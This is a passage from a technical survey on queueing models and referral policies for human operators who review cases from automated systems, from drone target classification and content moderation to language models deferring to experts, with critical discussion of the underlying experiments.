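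The calculations so far give the operator a constant average speed. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, instead make review time depend on how busy the operator has recently been. They track this with a number x between 0 and 1, which rises while the operator works and falls during rest:

rate of change of x = (b − x) / τ

Here b is 1 during a review and 0 otherwise, and τ sets how long past work keeps its effect. If τ is 300 seconds, an operator who starts completely rested and works without a break reaches x = 0.63 after 300 seconds. The value of x when a review begins determines how long that review takes.

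For their numerical examples Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, use the curve

S(x) = 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds

Review time follows a U-shaped curve. It falls from 99 seconds when x is 0 to a minimum of about 21 seconds at x = 0.58, then rises to 61 seconds for someone who has been working continuously.

A temporary burst of cases can leave such an operator permanently behind. Suppose a case arrives every 40 seconds and τ is 300 seconds. The operator settles into reviews of about 22 seconds with 18 seconds of rest between them. Then 20 extra cases arrive at once. If the operator works through them without a pause, x passes 0.8 after about four minutes, and within seven minutes each review takes more than 40 seconds. From then on, cases arrive faster than the operator finishes them, so the backlog grows indefinitely even though the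 arrival rate has returned to its old level. An operator with a constant 22-second review time would have cleared the same burst in about 16 minutes.

Savla and Frazzoli's remedy is a release threshold, which is separate from the platform's referral threshold. Software holds back the next case until x has fallen to a set level, even if the queue is long. For this curve and time constant, the best release threshold is about 0.66. At that threshold, the operator spends roughly 22 seconds on each review and then rests for 11, completing about 107 cases an hour, compared with 59 for an operator who never rests. With the release threshold, the burst of 20 clears in about an hour.

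They consider a cycle in which the operator reviews a case and then rests until x returns to its starting value. Some starting value makes this cycle as short as possible. They prove that any schedule for n cases that returns x to its starting value takes at least as long as n of these shortest cycles, so no other way of timing the releases can sustain a higher arrival rate.

This result concerns whether the backlog stays finite, a much weaker requirement than meeting a deadline. At exactly the highest sustainable rate, an existing backlog never shrinks. The gate makes even urgent cases wait while the operator rests, and it never drops a case. The 2009 proof also assumes that identical cases arrive at regular intervals.

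The later paper lets the amount of work per case vary and finds, surprisingly, that mixing large and small cases raises the highest sustainable arrival rate. In its most extreme example, 99.5% of cases contain almost no work, while the other 0.5% take more than an hour even at the operator's best speed. But the model fixes the operator's speed at the start of each case, so an operator who starts an hour-long case at top speed keeps that speed until the end. Much of the advantage of mixing cases may come from that assumption.

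Later work avoids this limitation. Jog, La and colleagues (2019), in *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, survey systems whose performance depends on recent use, including human operators, batteries and transmitters that heat up. They describe a model by Lin and colleagues in which arrivals are random and the operator's speed keeps changing during a task. A release threshold still sustains the highest arrival rate, and a designer can find the best threshold by calculating the output for each possible one. Lin and colleagues also look for schedules that keep the backlog finite with as little operator work as possible.

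### Dropping some cases to judge others properly

An overloaded operator may hurry instead of slowing down. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues therefore let the time per case vary in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), and ask how much time each case should get. They assume that the chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve as the operator spends longer on a case. A very short look is nearly useless, accuracy then rises quickly, and further looking adds little.

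In their simplest problem, the operator has a fixed amount of time for a batch of identical cases. The best plan is to pick some number of cases, divide the time equally among them and ignore the rest. Suppose there are ten cases and 200 seconds, and that a 20-second review gives a 20% chance of a correct answer while a 40-second review gives 90%. Reviewing all ten for 20 seconds each yields two correct answers on average, while reviewing five for 40 seconds each yields 4.5.

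When cases keep arriving and lose value as they wait, each second spent on one case reduces the total value of the waiting cases in proportion to their number. In the simpler version of the problem, where all the cases are present from the start, the best review time gets shorter as the penalty for delay rises, until a review would be too short to be worth doing. The best time then jumps to zero, meaning the operator should skip the case. Srivastava and colleagues show that the optimal policy may also skip cases when new ones keep arriving.

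The recommendation depends on the accuracy curve. If the first few seconds of viewing were the most informative, as they may be for an obvious false referral, the best plan for a fixed amount of time would be to divide it equally among all cases and drop none. The model also gives a point for each correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one. For an armed drone, wrongly identifying a truck as a target is far worse than leaving it unexamined, and if the model penalized such errors, the best plan could well be fewer and longer reviews. Dropping a case also leaves it to the drone's default action.

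### How much evidence supports the U-shaped curve

Savla and Frazzoli base the shape of their curve on the Yerkes-Dodson law, which they describe as a well-known empirical law that human performance rises with mental arousal up to a point and then falls. Jog and colleagues describe it similarly. The law comes from a 1908 paper, *The relation of strength of stimulus to rapidity of habit-formation*, in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose the right passage by giving them electric shocks for mistakes.

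Applying this to a drone operator means treating the strength of a shock as mental arousal, arousal as the share of time recently spent working, and the speed at which a mouse learns as the speed at which a trained person judges an image. The 1908 experiment is poor evidence that people perform badly both when bored and when overloaded, though they may well do so, and it can't show that reviews are fastest at x = 0.58.

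The numbers in the curve come from people classifying targets. *Humans-in-the-Loop Target Classification* (Temple, Savla and Frazzoli, 2008) describes the kind of problem the group was studying. Targets appear at random in an area, drones fly to them and record video, and operators classify what the video shows. Savla and Frazzoli call the experimental support for their model "loose", and in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (Frazzoli and Savla, 2012) they claim only "preliminary empirical evidence".

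A U-shape in such data could also have other causes. Someone with little to do has no reason to hurry, so reviews may be long at low utilization even if the person is no less capable. Long reviews also raise utilization themselves. If two people receive cases at the same rate, the slower one will be busier, and a graph of their combined results would show longer reviews at higher utilization even if neither person slowed down. A run of difficult cases would have the same effect within one person's data. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the same people equally difficult cases at different rates.

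The air-taxi data come close to that comparison, and the pilots didn't slow down. When they went from four aircraft to 12, their ratings of their own workload rose almost to the top of the scale, but the average radio exchange shortened slightly, from 14.6 seconds to 13.6. The mean fell for every type of call. This doesn't refute the curve, since the calls followed a script and the controller did part of the talking, but it does show that pilots can feel overloaded without working more slowly. Errors such as using the wrong call sign were common with both fleet sizes.

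Overload may affect accuracy more than speed in some people. In an MIT master's thesis, *Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues*, Siew (2011) tested workload control with multiple-choice verbal analogies and grouped participants by whether workload affected their speed or their error rate. Siew counted only correct answers as useful output and concluded that controlling workload improved performance, but presented the experiment as a proof of concept. Verbal analogies are also very different from drone video. Ward and Martins (2016), in *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels*, present a related model in which the chance of failure depends on recent use, and apply it to an operator's visual search.

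A designer who monitors only the queue would miss the second group, because operators who answer quickly but wrongly keep the queue short. Before adding a release threshold to a real system, a designer would need to measure its operators' review times and errors at several arrival rates. If neither gets worse at high utilization, forced rests would only lengthen the delay.

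## Which cases should be referred, and how many?

The delays calculated so far assume that each platform refers 1.2 cases an hour, but the designer largely chooses that figure. A platform that makes 24 detections an hour refers 1.2 of them if its thresholds send 5% to the operator. If the designer narrows the uncertain band until only 2.5% go to the operator, the platform refers 0.6, and the same operator can serve twice as many platforms. If the fleet instead stays at 90 platforms, the lower referral rate cuts utilization from 0.9 to 0.45 and the mean total delay from 300 seconds to about 55.

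In exchange, the software on those 90 platforms decides 54 more cases an hour without the operator, all of which it had classed as doubtful. If it gets a quarter of them wrong, it makes 13 or 14 mistakes an hour that the operator might have caught.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) simulates many pairs of lower and upper thresholds and plots decision quality against the amount of human review each pair requires. The best pairs form a frontier, where a designer with a fixed review budget can look up the highest achievable F1 score and the thresholds that produce it. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real targets found. It weights missed targets and false alarms equally, which makes it a poor measure for weapons, and the paper cautions that F1 doesn't suit every application.

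Such a frontier helps a designer choose which cases to refer when the number of referrals is fixed. To set that number, the designer also needs to know how the reviewer performs as cases accumulate.

### When more referrals mean more errors

Suppose software has two minutes to label 30 objects on a radar screen, half of them hostile. It mislabels 18.5% of the objects on average. A careful person mislabels only 8.8%, but takes 12 seconds per object and so can label only ten in that time. The system gives a random label to any referred object the person doesn't reach.

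| Objects referred | Person's errors | Errors from random labels | Software's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.9 |

Referring ten cases gives a better result than using the software alone, but referring 14 or more gives a worse one. The person is more accurate than the software throughout, so a designer who compared only the two error rates would refer every case and nearly double the errors.

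In this example, the random labels cause all the extra errors. If the software's own label stood whenever the person ran out of time, referring 15 or 30 objects would produce the same 4.6 errors as referring ten. Overload would still do harm if the person hurried and made more mistakes, or if the objects left unreviewed were the ones that most needed a person.

### The referral index

The error rates and the 12 seconds come from Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, which was partly funded by Canada's Department of National Defence. They consider a batch of cases that are all present at once. The software estimates the probability, p, that each object is hostile, then either labels the object or refers it to a person. The model describes the person by two error rates, both of which depend on the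 task load, w, the number of cases referred in that round.

In their experiment, missing a hostile object costs 12 points and a false alarm costs 8. The software picks the cheaper label, so for each object

software's expected cost = the smaller of 12p and 8(1 − p)

person's expected cost = 12p × miss rate at load w + 8(1 − p) × false-alarm rate at load w

referral index = software's expected cost − person's expected cost

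A designer can also add a fixed charge for each referral, which the experiment set at zero. At a light load, a person who follows the instructions correctly misses 13% of hostile objects and raises a false alarm on 4.6% of the others. At a load of 15, the person still finishes only ten and the other five get random labels, which raises both error rates. These rates give the following costs and indices:

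| Probability hostile | Software's cost | Person's cost, light load | Index, light load | Index, load of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 | −1.05 |
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 0.84 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 0.60 | 3.20 | 1.08 | 2.12 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.50 | −1.10 | −2.57 |

The most useful case to refer has a 0.4 probability of being hostile, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. Referring the object at 0.95 does harm even when the person has plenty of time, since the software has only a 5% chance of being wrong about it and the person misses 13% of hostile objects. This result assumes that the person judges each case without seeing the software's estimate. The right thresholds also depend on how busy the person is. The index is positive for probabilities between about 0.03 and 0.83 at a light load, but only between 0.15 and 0.68 at a load of 15.

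For each possible load w, the algorithm calculates every case's index, ranks the cases, and adds up the top w indices. It then picks the load with the largest sum and refers the top w cases at that load. Kaza and colleagues prove that this minimises the expected cost. If the software decided every case, the batch would have a fixed total cost, and referring a case reduces that total by the case's index. The best choice for a given load is therefore the cases with the highest indices, and trying every load finds the best number to refer.

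The search over loads matters because a case can have a positive index and still not be worth referring. Suppose a batch contains ten objects at 0.4 and five at 0.6. Referring only the first ten saves 39.6 points, while referring all 15 saves 30.1. Each of the extra five has an index of 0.74, but the heavier load makes the person less reliable on the first ten.

### Two experiments on a radar screen

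Kaza and colleagues first measured how people's error rates change with load. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude, weapons and response to an identification signal. They followed a printed decision tree to label each dot hostile or non-hostile. After three practice rounds, they did 24 two-minute rounds, six each at loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15. The researchers interpolated the error rates for the loads in between.

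The results stayed within 0.1 of the predictions of a simple model, in which people spend 12 seconds on each object until time runs out, and the system then labels the rest at random. The first experiment therefore mostly measured people running out of time. It provides little evidence that they judged the objects they reached less accurately.

A second group then worked with software that used a simpler decision tree. The software correctly labelled 81% of hostile objects and raised false alarms on 18% of the others. For a person who followed the full tree, the figures were 87% and 4.6%. The researchers generated 12 batches of 30 objects, and each participant did every batch twice, once under each of two referral policies. One policy used the referral index, and the other sent the person seven objects chosen at random. Each participant did the 24 rounds in random order. The index policy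 rarely referred more than nine objects in a round and referred between 70 and 100 in total, compared with 84 for the random policy.

The index policy had a significantly lower cost (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). The researchers also report a significant "worst-case" test, but as they describe it, the test adds a standard deviation to the cost of random referral and subtracts one from the cost of the index policy. This widens the gap, so the test isn't stricter.

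Beating random referral shows little, because any designer who has uncertainty scores would use them. The experiment didn't include the obvious alternative, a fixed band of scores like the one the drone uses for trucks. A simulation in the same paper makes a closer comparison. Across 25 simulated settings, the index policy had at least 15% lower cost than random referral, but it did almost exactly as well as a policy that always referred the same number of cases and used the index only to choose them. In those settings, adjusting the number of referrals from batch to batch added very little to the benefit of choosing the right cases.

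The second experiment also provides little evidence about overload. At 12 seconds each, seven objects take 84 seconds and nine take 108, so a typical participant could finish either number within the round. The random labels for unfinished objects affected this experiment mainly through the first experiment's error rates, which determined how many objects the policies referred. The researchers chose random labels for convenience and say that another rule could replace them. If unfinished objects had kept the software's label, a load of 15 would have looked much less harmful, and the best number of referrals might have been higher.

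The researchers discarded participants who completed less than 55% of their tasks, which left 18 of the 28 people in the first experiment and 14 of the 15 in the second. In the first experiment, anyone below the cutoff averaged more than about 20 seconds per object. The remaining error rates describe people who mostly kept up, and a system tuned to them would refer too many cases to a slower operator. The participants were members of the public, with median ages of 26 and 25, doing a task with written rules, so a designer would need to measure error rates again for trained operators looking at real images.

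### Charging each referral for the delay it causes

Kaza and colleagues start each batch with no earlier cases waiting. When cases arrive continuously, a referral also delays the cases behind it. In the simple queue model with 50 platforms, one extra referral adds about 60 seconds to the total waiting time of other cases. With 90 platforms, it adds about 45 minutes, spread over many cases. A referral that would be worth making when the operator has few cases can therefore do more harm than good when the workload is high.

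*Queue & AI* (2026) includes this added waiting in the decision about how long a person should spend checking an AI draft. It values reviewer time by the extra waiting that a little more review would cause. That value affects how long people review, which affects the queue and therefore the value itself. The paper looks for a value that is consistent with the review times and queue it leads to.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, apply a similar charge to individual referrals. They study social media, where Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Software immediately keeps or removes each new post and decides whether to refer it to a reviewer. Wrongly keeping or removing a post does harm in every period until a reviewer reverses the decision or the post's lifetime ends.

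Let r be the expected harm per period if the software's decision stands, and ℓ the post's lifetime in periods. Without review, the expected harm is r × ℓ. The software refers the post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

where β = 1/√(K × longest lifetime) and K is the number of types. With four types that all last 900 periods, β is 1/60. The software refers a type with r = 0.4 as long as no more than six such posts are waiting, and a type with r = 0.1 as long as no more than one is. Each queue therefore has a maximum length, and the referral threshold rises and falls with the backlog.

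The value of r can be high even when the average score looks safe. Suppose every post of one type does 0.1 units of harm. The average is close to the borderline, but a reviewer would learn nothing because removing the post is always right. In another type, 90% of posts do one unit of good and 10% do five units of harm. The average is clearly good, so the software keeps them all, but each unreviewed post brings an expected 0.5 units of avoidable harm per period. A rule that refers posts with averages near the borderline would refer the first type and miss the second. A drone's designer faces the same problem with a type of vehicle that is almost always harmless but very occasionally carries a bomb.

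Lykouris and Weng compare policies with an idealised plan that has the same reviewing capacity and no waiting. If the software decides everything, the excess harm relative to this plan can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. Referring everything can be just as bad, because the queue grows until reviewers reach posts only after their lifetimes have ended. A fixed threshold can fail in the same way if every arriving post falls outside the band. Under the congestion rule, the excess harm grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime, so the bound doubles if posts last four times as long. No fixed deterministic rule can improve on this square-root growth in every setting.

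In a simulation of 500,000 periods, posts always arrived faster than the reviewers could clear them, and staffing regularly fell from nine reviewers to two. The rule's excess harm still stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. Policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that was given the arrival rates and staffing levels and adjusted its referrals to them.

### Language models and busy experts

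*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that can pass questions to human experts. The language model answers each question 20 times, and the software uses the number of matching answers as a confidence level. The software then either gives the most common answer or refers the question. In the main tests, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a referral and 0.03 per round for each waiting question.

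The best policy compares the expected penalty for a wrong answer with the full penalty for a referral, including future waiting. This gives an accuracy threshold that falls as the queue grows, so the software accepts less reliable answers when the experts are busy. With these penalties, and a 35% chance in each round that the experts finish a question, the threshold never exceeds about 69%, so the software keeps an answer that is 70% likely to be right even when the queue is empty.

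The accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at the start, so the software has to estimate it from the experts' answers. Saketos and colleagues prove that their method's extra loss, compared with a policy given the accuracies, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the average extra loss per question approaches zero. If every accuracy is clearly above or below the relevant thresholds, the extra loss grows only logarithmically. They also prove that no method can improve on the square-root rate in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

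They tested it on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using small Qwen language models and simulated experts who always gave the correct answer. For the 4-billion-parameter language model on the medical questions, the extra cost over 50,000 questions was:

| Chance that experts finish a question each round | Learns accuracy, counts the queue | Learns accuracy, ignores the queue | Counts the queue, trusts the confidence score |
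|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 10,060 | 532 |
| 50% | 70 | 2,680 | 1,767 |
| 100% | 113 | 158 | 2,511 |

Ignoring the queue does little harm when experts answer immediately and a great deal when they are slow. The last column gives the results when a designer sets thresholds on an uncertainty score without checking it. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the language model was right only 79% of the time, and below full agreement the score was almost uninformative about accuracy. On some of the mathematics problems the score was more informative, and using it unchecked was competitive over the same kind of run.

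### What the software never learns

The experts' answers also reveal the software's mistakes. If the software stops referring a kind of case, it gets no more evidence about such cases, and its mistakes on them can continue indefinitely.

Software that estimates a language model's accuracy from the observed average can stop referring questions too early. If the model is right half the time at one confidence level, but the first answer an expert checks at that level is correct, the software estimates its accuracy there at 100%. It then stops referring such questions, so it gets no more data to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues tested software of this kind in 100 runs with one language model on the same mathematics problems. Its extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658, and in every setting the runs with fewer referrals tended to have higher costs. Their method avoids this problem by using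 a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. The estimate is zero before any reviews, which favours referral until evidence accumulates.

Competition for reviewers can have the same effect. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos have much shorter lifetimes. A long queue of text posts has already formed before the first video arrives. The software always sends reviewers to the longer queue, so they never see a video. With no evidence against videos, it keeps all of them. A simulation of 100,000 periods produced this result. Giving the software optimistic estimates of a review's benefit didn't help, because they counted only the benefit for the post under review, not what the software could learn from its label about later posts.

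Their remedy is a second queue for cases the software would learn from. If the evidence about a type doesn't yet show whether its posts are harmful on average, the software places one post of that type in this queue, and reviewers take it next. The queue never holds more than one post, and the number of posts sent there grows only with the logarithm of time. In the simulation, the software soon learned to remove videos.

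For the drone, the equivalent is the truck under a tarpaulin that scores 0.05 and is never referred to anyone. Reviewing a random 1% of discarded detections would eventually reveal such errors, but it would add to the operator's workload. Fifty platforms discard or report 1,140 detections an hour without a referral, so reviewing 1% of them adds about 11 reviews an hour and raises utilization from 0.5 to about 0.6. With 90 platforms, utilization would rise from 0.9 to 1.07, which one operator cannot sustain. If one detection in 1,000 is a missed weapon, a reviewer checking the 1% sample from 50 platforms would find one about every 88 hours. Because these checks are for learning, someone else could do them later, although Lykouris and Weng warn that setting aside separate staff wastes capacity when the number of posts fluctuates.

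### What military use would require

Lykouris and Weng's rule relies on the software acting first and a person correcting it later. A moderator can restore a post that software wrongly removed, but nobody can reverse a strike, so an armed drone's first action would have to be one that a person can still undo, such as continuing to watch the truck. Their square-root guarantee also depends on knowing how long each case will matter, but a truck may stay in view for ten minutes or drive into a garage after 20 seconds.

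Both congestion rules let the software decide more cases alone when people are busiest. That may be acceptable when a drone is choosing which images to report. But if every engagement needs human consent, the threshold for those cases can't move with the queue, so the commander has to use fewer platforms, add operators or leave some targets unattended. An enemy could also exploit a moving threshold by sending out decoys until the queue is so long that the software stops referring cases.

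The reviewers in both of these models never make mistakes. Kaza and colleagues model human error that grows with load, but not a continuing queue. A military system would need a rule that handles both. It would also need error rates for the cases it refers, because Kaza and colleagues assume that, for a given type of object, the person is no more likely to err on cases that are hard for the software. In their experiment the person had the more detailed decision tree. When a person and a classifier look at the same blurred image, both may well misread the tarpaulin, and the referral index would then overstate the value of asking the person.

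The learning methods need correct labels too. Exam questions come with an answer key, but after a drone leaves, often nobody finds out what was in the truck. If the software treats the operator's judgement as the truth, it learns to repeat the operator's mistakes, and more reviews of the same kind won't correct them. The methods also depend on what they have learned staying true, but an enemy who notices which vehicles the drones ignore has good reason to start using those vehicles.

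## In what order should the operator take waiting cases?

When several cases are waiting, either the operator or the software has to choose which one comes next. Suppose three cases arrived in the order A, B, C, and all are waiting now:

| Case | Review time | Due in | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 70 s | 10 |
| B | 10 s | 80 s | 1 |
| C | 20 s | 30 s | 3 |

A case earns its worth only if the operator finishes it by its deadline. All three together need 90 seconds, but the last deadline is in 80, so at least one will be late. Four common rules give very different results:

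| Rule | Order | Finished on time | Value saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, C | A and B | 11 |
| Shortest review first | B, C, A | B and C | 4 |
| Earliest deadline first | C, A, B | C | 3 |
| Highest value first | A, C, B | A | 10 |

The operator can save at most 11, by taking A, then B, and dropping C. A and C must both start within ten seconds, so saving one means losing the other, while B can wait for 70 seconds. First come, first served also saves 11 here, but only because of the order in which the cases happened to arrive. In the opposite order, it would have saved 4. Highest value first would also save 11 if the software skipped C once its deadline had passed.

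The best plan depends more on A's review time than on its value. If A takes 60 seconds, starting with it is right as long as it is worth more than 3. If A takes 71 seconds, the operator saves nothing, because A is late, C has expired and too little time remains to finish B. When the review time is uncertain, starting with A has the higher expected value only if the chance of finishing it within 70 seconds is above 36%.

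### Why deadline order fails under overload

Earliest deadline first does worst in this example, but it would do best if A took 50 seconds. The operator would then finish C at 20 seconds, A at 70 and B at 80, saving all 14 points, which none of the other three rules would do.

If any order can meet every deadline, taking cases in order of deadline, earliest first, will too. In a schedule that meets every deadline but isn't in this order, some case comes immediately before one with an earlier deadline. Swapping the two makes the case with the earlier deadline finish sooner. The other case now finishes when the earlier-deadline case used to, which was before the earlier deadline and therefore before its own. Repeating such swaps produces deadline order without making any case late.

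When no order can meet every deadline, the operator must miss at least one, and taking cases in deadline order doesn't help choose which. The operator spends 20 seconds on C because its deadline is closest, which makes A ten seconds late, and reviewing A anyway makes B late too. Skipping cases that can no longer be finished on time would let the operator meet the deadlines for B and C, but not A.

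Constant overload is worse. If a case arrives every 25 seconds, takes 30 seconds to review and is due 100 seconds after it arrives, each case waits five seconds longer than the one before. The first 15 finish on time and every later one is late, although the operator never stops working. Turning away one case in six would let the operator finish the other five on time.

A better method is to choose which cases to keep and then take those in deadline order. To save as many cases as possible, software can go through them in deadline order and, whenever one would be late, drop the longest review chosen so far. In the example, this keeps B and C. To save the most value, the software has to compare combinations of cases. Twenty waiting cases have more than a million combinations, but standard optimisation methods can find the best one without checking them all.

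### Delay cost divided by review time

Many cases have no sharp deadline and simply cost more the longer they wait, such as a delivery robot stuck at a kerb. For these, the operator should take the case with the highest

priority = cost per second of delay / expected review time

Suppose A, B and C had no deadlines, and each case's worth were instead the penalty for each second it is delayed. Taking A before C makes C wait an extra 60 seconds, for a penalty of 180. Taking C before A makes A wait an extra 20 seconds, for a penalty of 200. A should therefore go first. It also has the higher ratio of penalty per second to handling time, since 10/60 is more than 3/20. The same comparison works for any two neighbouring cases, so sorting all the cases by this ratio, highest first, gives the lowest total penalty. The order A, C, B gives a total of 930, compared with 940 for first come, first served,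 950 for deadline order and 1,000 for shortest first.

This is Smith's rule, called the cμ rule in queueing theory. It is optimal for one operator who doesn't interrupt reviews, if each case loses value at a constant rate while it waits and its expected review time doesn't depend on the order. It also gives the lowest long-run average loss when cases arrive at random. If all cases lose value at the same rate, the rule becomes shortest review first. It isn't optimal for cases with deadlines, which may lose no value until the last possible starting time and then lose all of it. In the original example, the rule would put C second, by which time C would have expired.

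Any fixed ranking can leave the lowest-ranked cases waiting almost indefinitely. In the earlier fleet of 90 platforms, nine in ten cases took ten seconds to review and one in ten took three and a half minutes. Taking the short cases first cuts the mean wait before review from 675 seconds to about 176, but the long cases, which need the most careful judgement, wait an average of 925 seconds. With 120 platforms that keep sending cases, short cases would still wait less than two minutes on average, but the backlog of long ones would grow by three or four an hour while the overload lasted.

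Software can prevent this by raising a case's rank as it waits, or by reserving some reviews for the oldest case. Both make the other cases wait longer. Under constant overload, some cases will still go unreviewed with either method, but they won't all be of one kind.

### How closely to look at each case

The operator can also clear a queue faster by looking at some cases in less detail. Gupta and Srivastava (2023), in *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, tested this with 100 people recruited online, in five groups of 20. Participants searched for mines in simulated underwater videos, which arrived at random and waited in a queue. They could watch each video slowly or at three times that speed. They also had to press a key when a green light turned red, and slow reactions suggested a high workload.

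The score for each video was 100 points multiplied by the share of mines found, minus 30 for each false alarm and 2 for each waiting video. The researchers used data from the first group to estimate how playback speed affected workload and how both affected detection. High workload greatly reduced the share of mines people found in fast videos but hardly reduced it in slow ones. The resulting policy was therefore to play videos slowly when the queue was short and the participant was probably overloaded, and fast otherwise.

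Participants who had their speed set by the policy scored an average of 1,666 over 48 videos, 26.5% more than the 1,317 averaged by those who chose their own (p = 0.017). Those who chose their own speed hardly adjusted it to the length of the queue. They also had the extra task of choosing, which may account for some of the difference.

Two other groups could also pass a video to software for a fixed 30 points. The policy now beat people's own choices by 50.3%, averaging 1,370 points to their 911, but both groups scored lower than their counterparts without this option. An extra option can't hurt a policy based on an accurate model, because the policy doesn't have to use it. Gupta and Srivastava suggest that the policy sent the software videos that some participants could have judged well even under high workload. The policy used the first group's average performance to predict how other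 people would do.

### Robots that decide whether to queue

In a balking queue, each robot looks at the line before it asks for help and may decide to manage alone. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, start from a model that Naor published in 1969. A robot joins if

value of help ≥ number of cases ahead × cost of waiting per minute × minutes per review

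If help is worth 4 points, each minute of waiting subtracts 1 point and each review takes half a minute, the robot joins the queue when no more than eight cases are ahead of it. This threshold is based only on the robot's own wait, not the delay it causes for robots that arrive later, so a team that follows it will queue too much. As his paper's title indicates, Naor proposes regulating the queue by "levying tolls". His model also leaves out what happens to a robot that goes without help.

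Raeissi and Farinelli therefore had five simulated boats learn by trial and error when to join the queue. The boats monitored water quality at 30 locations and needed help with three kinds of problem. A boat that tried to manage alone had a 90% chance of failure with a low battery, 40% when crossing a dangerous area and 20% when about to lose its connection. A failure took the operator longer to fix than the original request would have.

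When the boats had access to the queue length, their total idle time was up to 68% lower than under first come, first served, and also lower than under shortest first. Their average waiting time was 40% lower than that of boats that learned in the same way without the queue length. Boats that each used only their own situation and the queue length even did better than a single learner that tracked the whole team and had to learn about over a million possible situations.

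Most of the reduction probably comes from sending the operator fewer cases, since boats in the other two systems had to refer every case. The operator was also simulated and never got tired or confused. Failures only lost time, which Raeissi and Farinelli consider acceptable for their boats. For a drone that might strike the wrong truck, the penalty for failure would have to be much higher, and the drone would presumably join the queue far more often.

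A planner can sometimes prevent the queue. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, consider driverless cars that need remote steering at traffic circles. If the cars follow one another along the same route, a planner can space them so that no two are in a circle at once. Putting the first two cars as close together as possible doesn't always give the shortest convoy, because it may leave no good place for the third. If the cars take different routes, finding the best spacing is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large instance quickly. A computer can check all the options for about five vehicles. If other traffic can change the gaps, the planner may have to send the cars one at a time, unless they can pull over and wait.

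### Do operators do better when software picks the next case?

The rules so far assume that a person works as well on a case software chose as on one they chose themselves. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in two experiments with simulated rescue robots (*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*). Participants looked for victims on the robots' cameras and, as a secondary task, steered robots out of trouble.

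In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots under three conditions: no alarms, a panel showing every robot in trouble, or one alarm at a time in order of arrival. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repair shouldn't have mattered. Participants found similar numbers of victims in all three conditions. With the full panel, though, they got to newly visible victims sooner, with delays totaling 1,303 seconds per session, compared with 1,548 when they saw one alarm at a time (p = 0.041). They also responded to failed robots faster with the full panel than with no alarms (933 seconds in total, compared with 1,210).

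In the second experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots with four kinds of failure, each with a different repair time. The software showed either every alarm, the oldest alarm, or the alarm with the shortest expected repair. Participants found about the same number of victims with each display, although shortest first should have worked best. Of the victims who appeared on camera, they missed an average of 15 when shown every alarm, 13 with shortest first and 11 with the oldest alarm. But with the oldest alarm, they marked more victims twice or in the wrong place. Response times to failures didn't differ significantly.

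Lewis and colleagues think that being told when to switch may reduce the benefit people get from a better order. Someone who chooses the next robot can finish a thought first, or pick one near the robot they have just helped. In a later analysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, they argue that good guidance can fail because it is given in a form that people find hard to follow.

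*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) appears to report the same second experiment but draws a more favourable conclusion, that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Shortest first was statistically as good as the best display on every measure except missed victims, while each of the other displays was worst on at least one measure. Both readings fit the results, because shortest first avoided the other displays' weaknesses but operators using it did not find more victims. Order matters only when several robots are waiting at once, which limits how much any rule could help with eight robots.

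### Schedules and prompts

Operators can also set their own order with the help of a schedule, but planning takes time away from handling cases. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an MIT laboratory report for Boeing, describes more fully the four-drone experiment in which participants with scheduling advice fixated on predicted clashes. The software highlighted these clashes on their timeline and greyed out the rest of the schedule. Participants often kept asking for a later deadline right up to the last moment, even when approval had become very unlikely.

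Participants with a plain table postponed cases only when they were about to miss a deadline, never to relieve a busy period. Those who had the timeline without the highlighting didn't over-plan either, so the timeline alone doesn't seem to cause over-planning. Because the advised display added both highlighting and recommendations, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Another drawback of the timeline was that many participants with either the plain or the highlighted version rarely looked at the map, and in many cases flew drones straight through danger areas. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed a target was due, even though the drone was circling somewhere else. Participants with the plain table had to compare its times with the clock on the map screen, so they kept looking at both.

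Across all the sessions, scores tended to be lower when the delays attributed to lost awareness were longer (a correlation of −0.89). The correlation with time spent in queues was weaker (−0.59), and that is the only delay that better ordering directly reduces. These correlations don't prove that the delays lowered the scores, but they suggest that helping operators notice requests mattered more in this task than ranking them.

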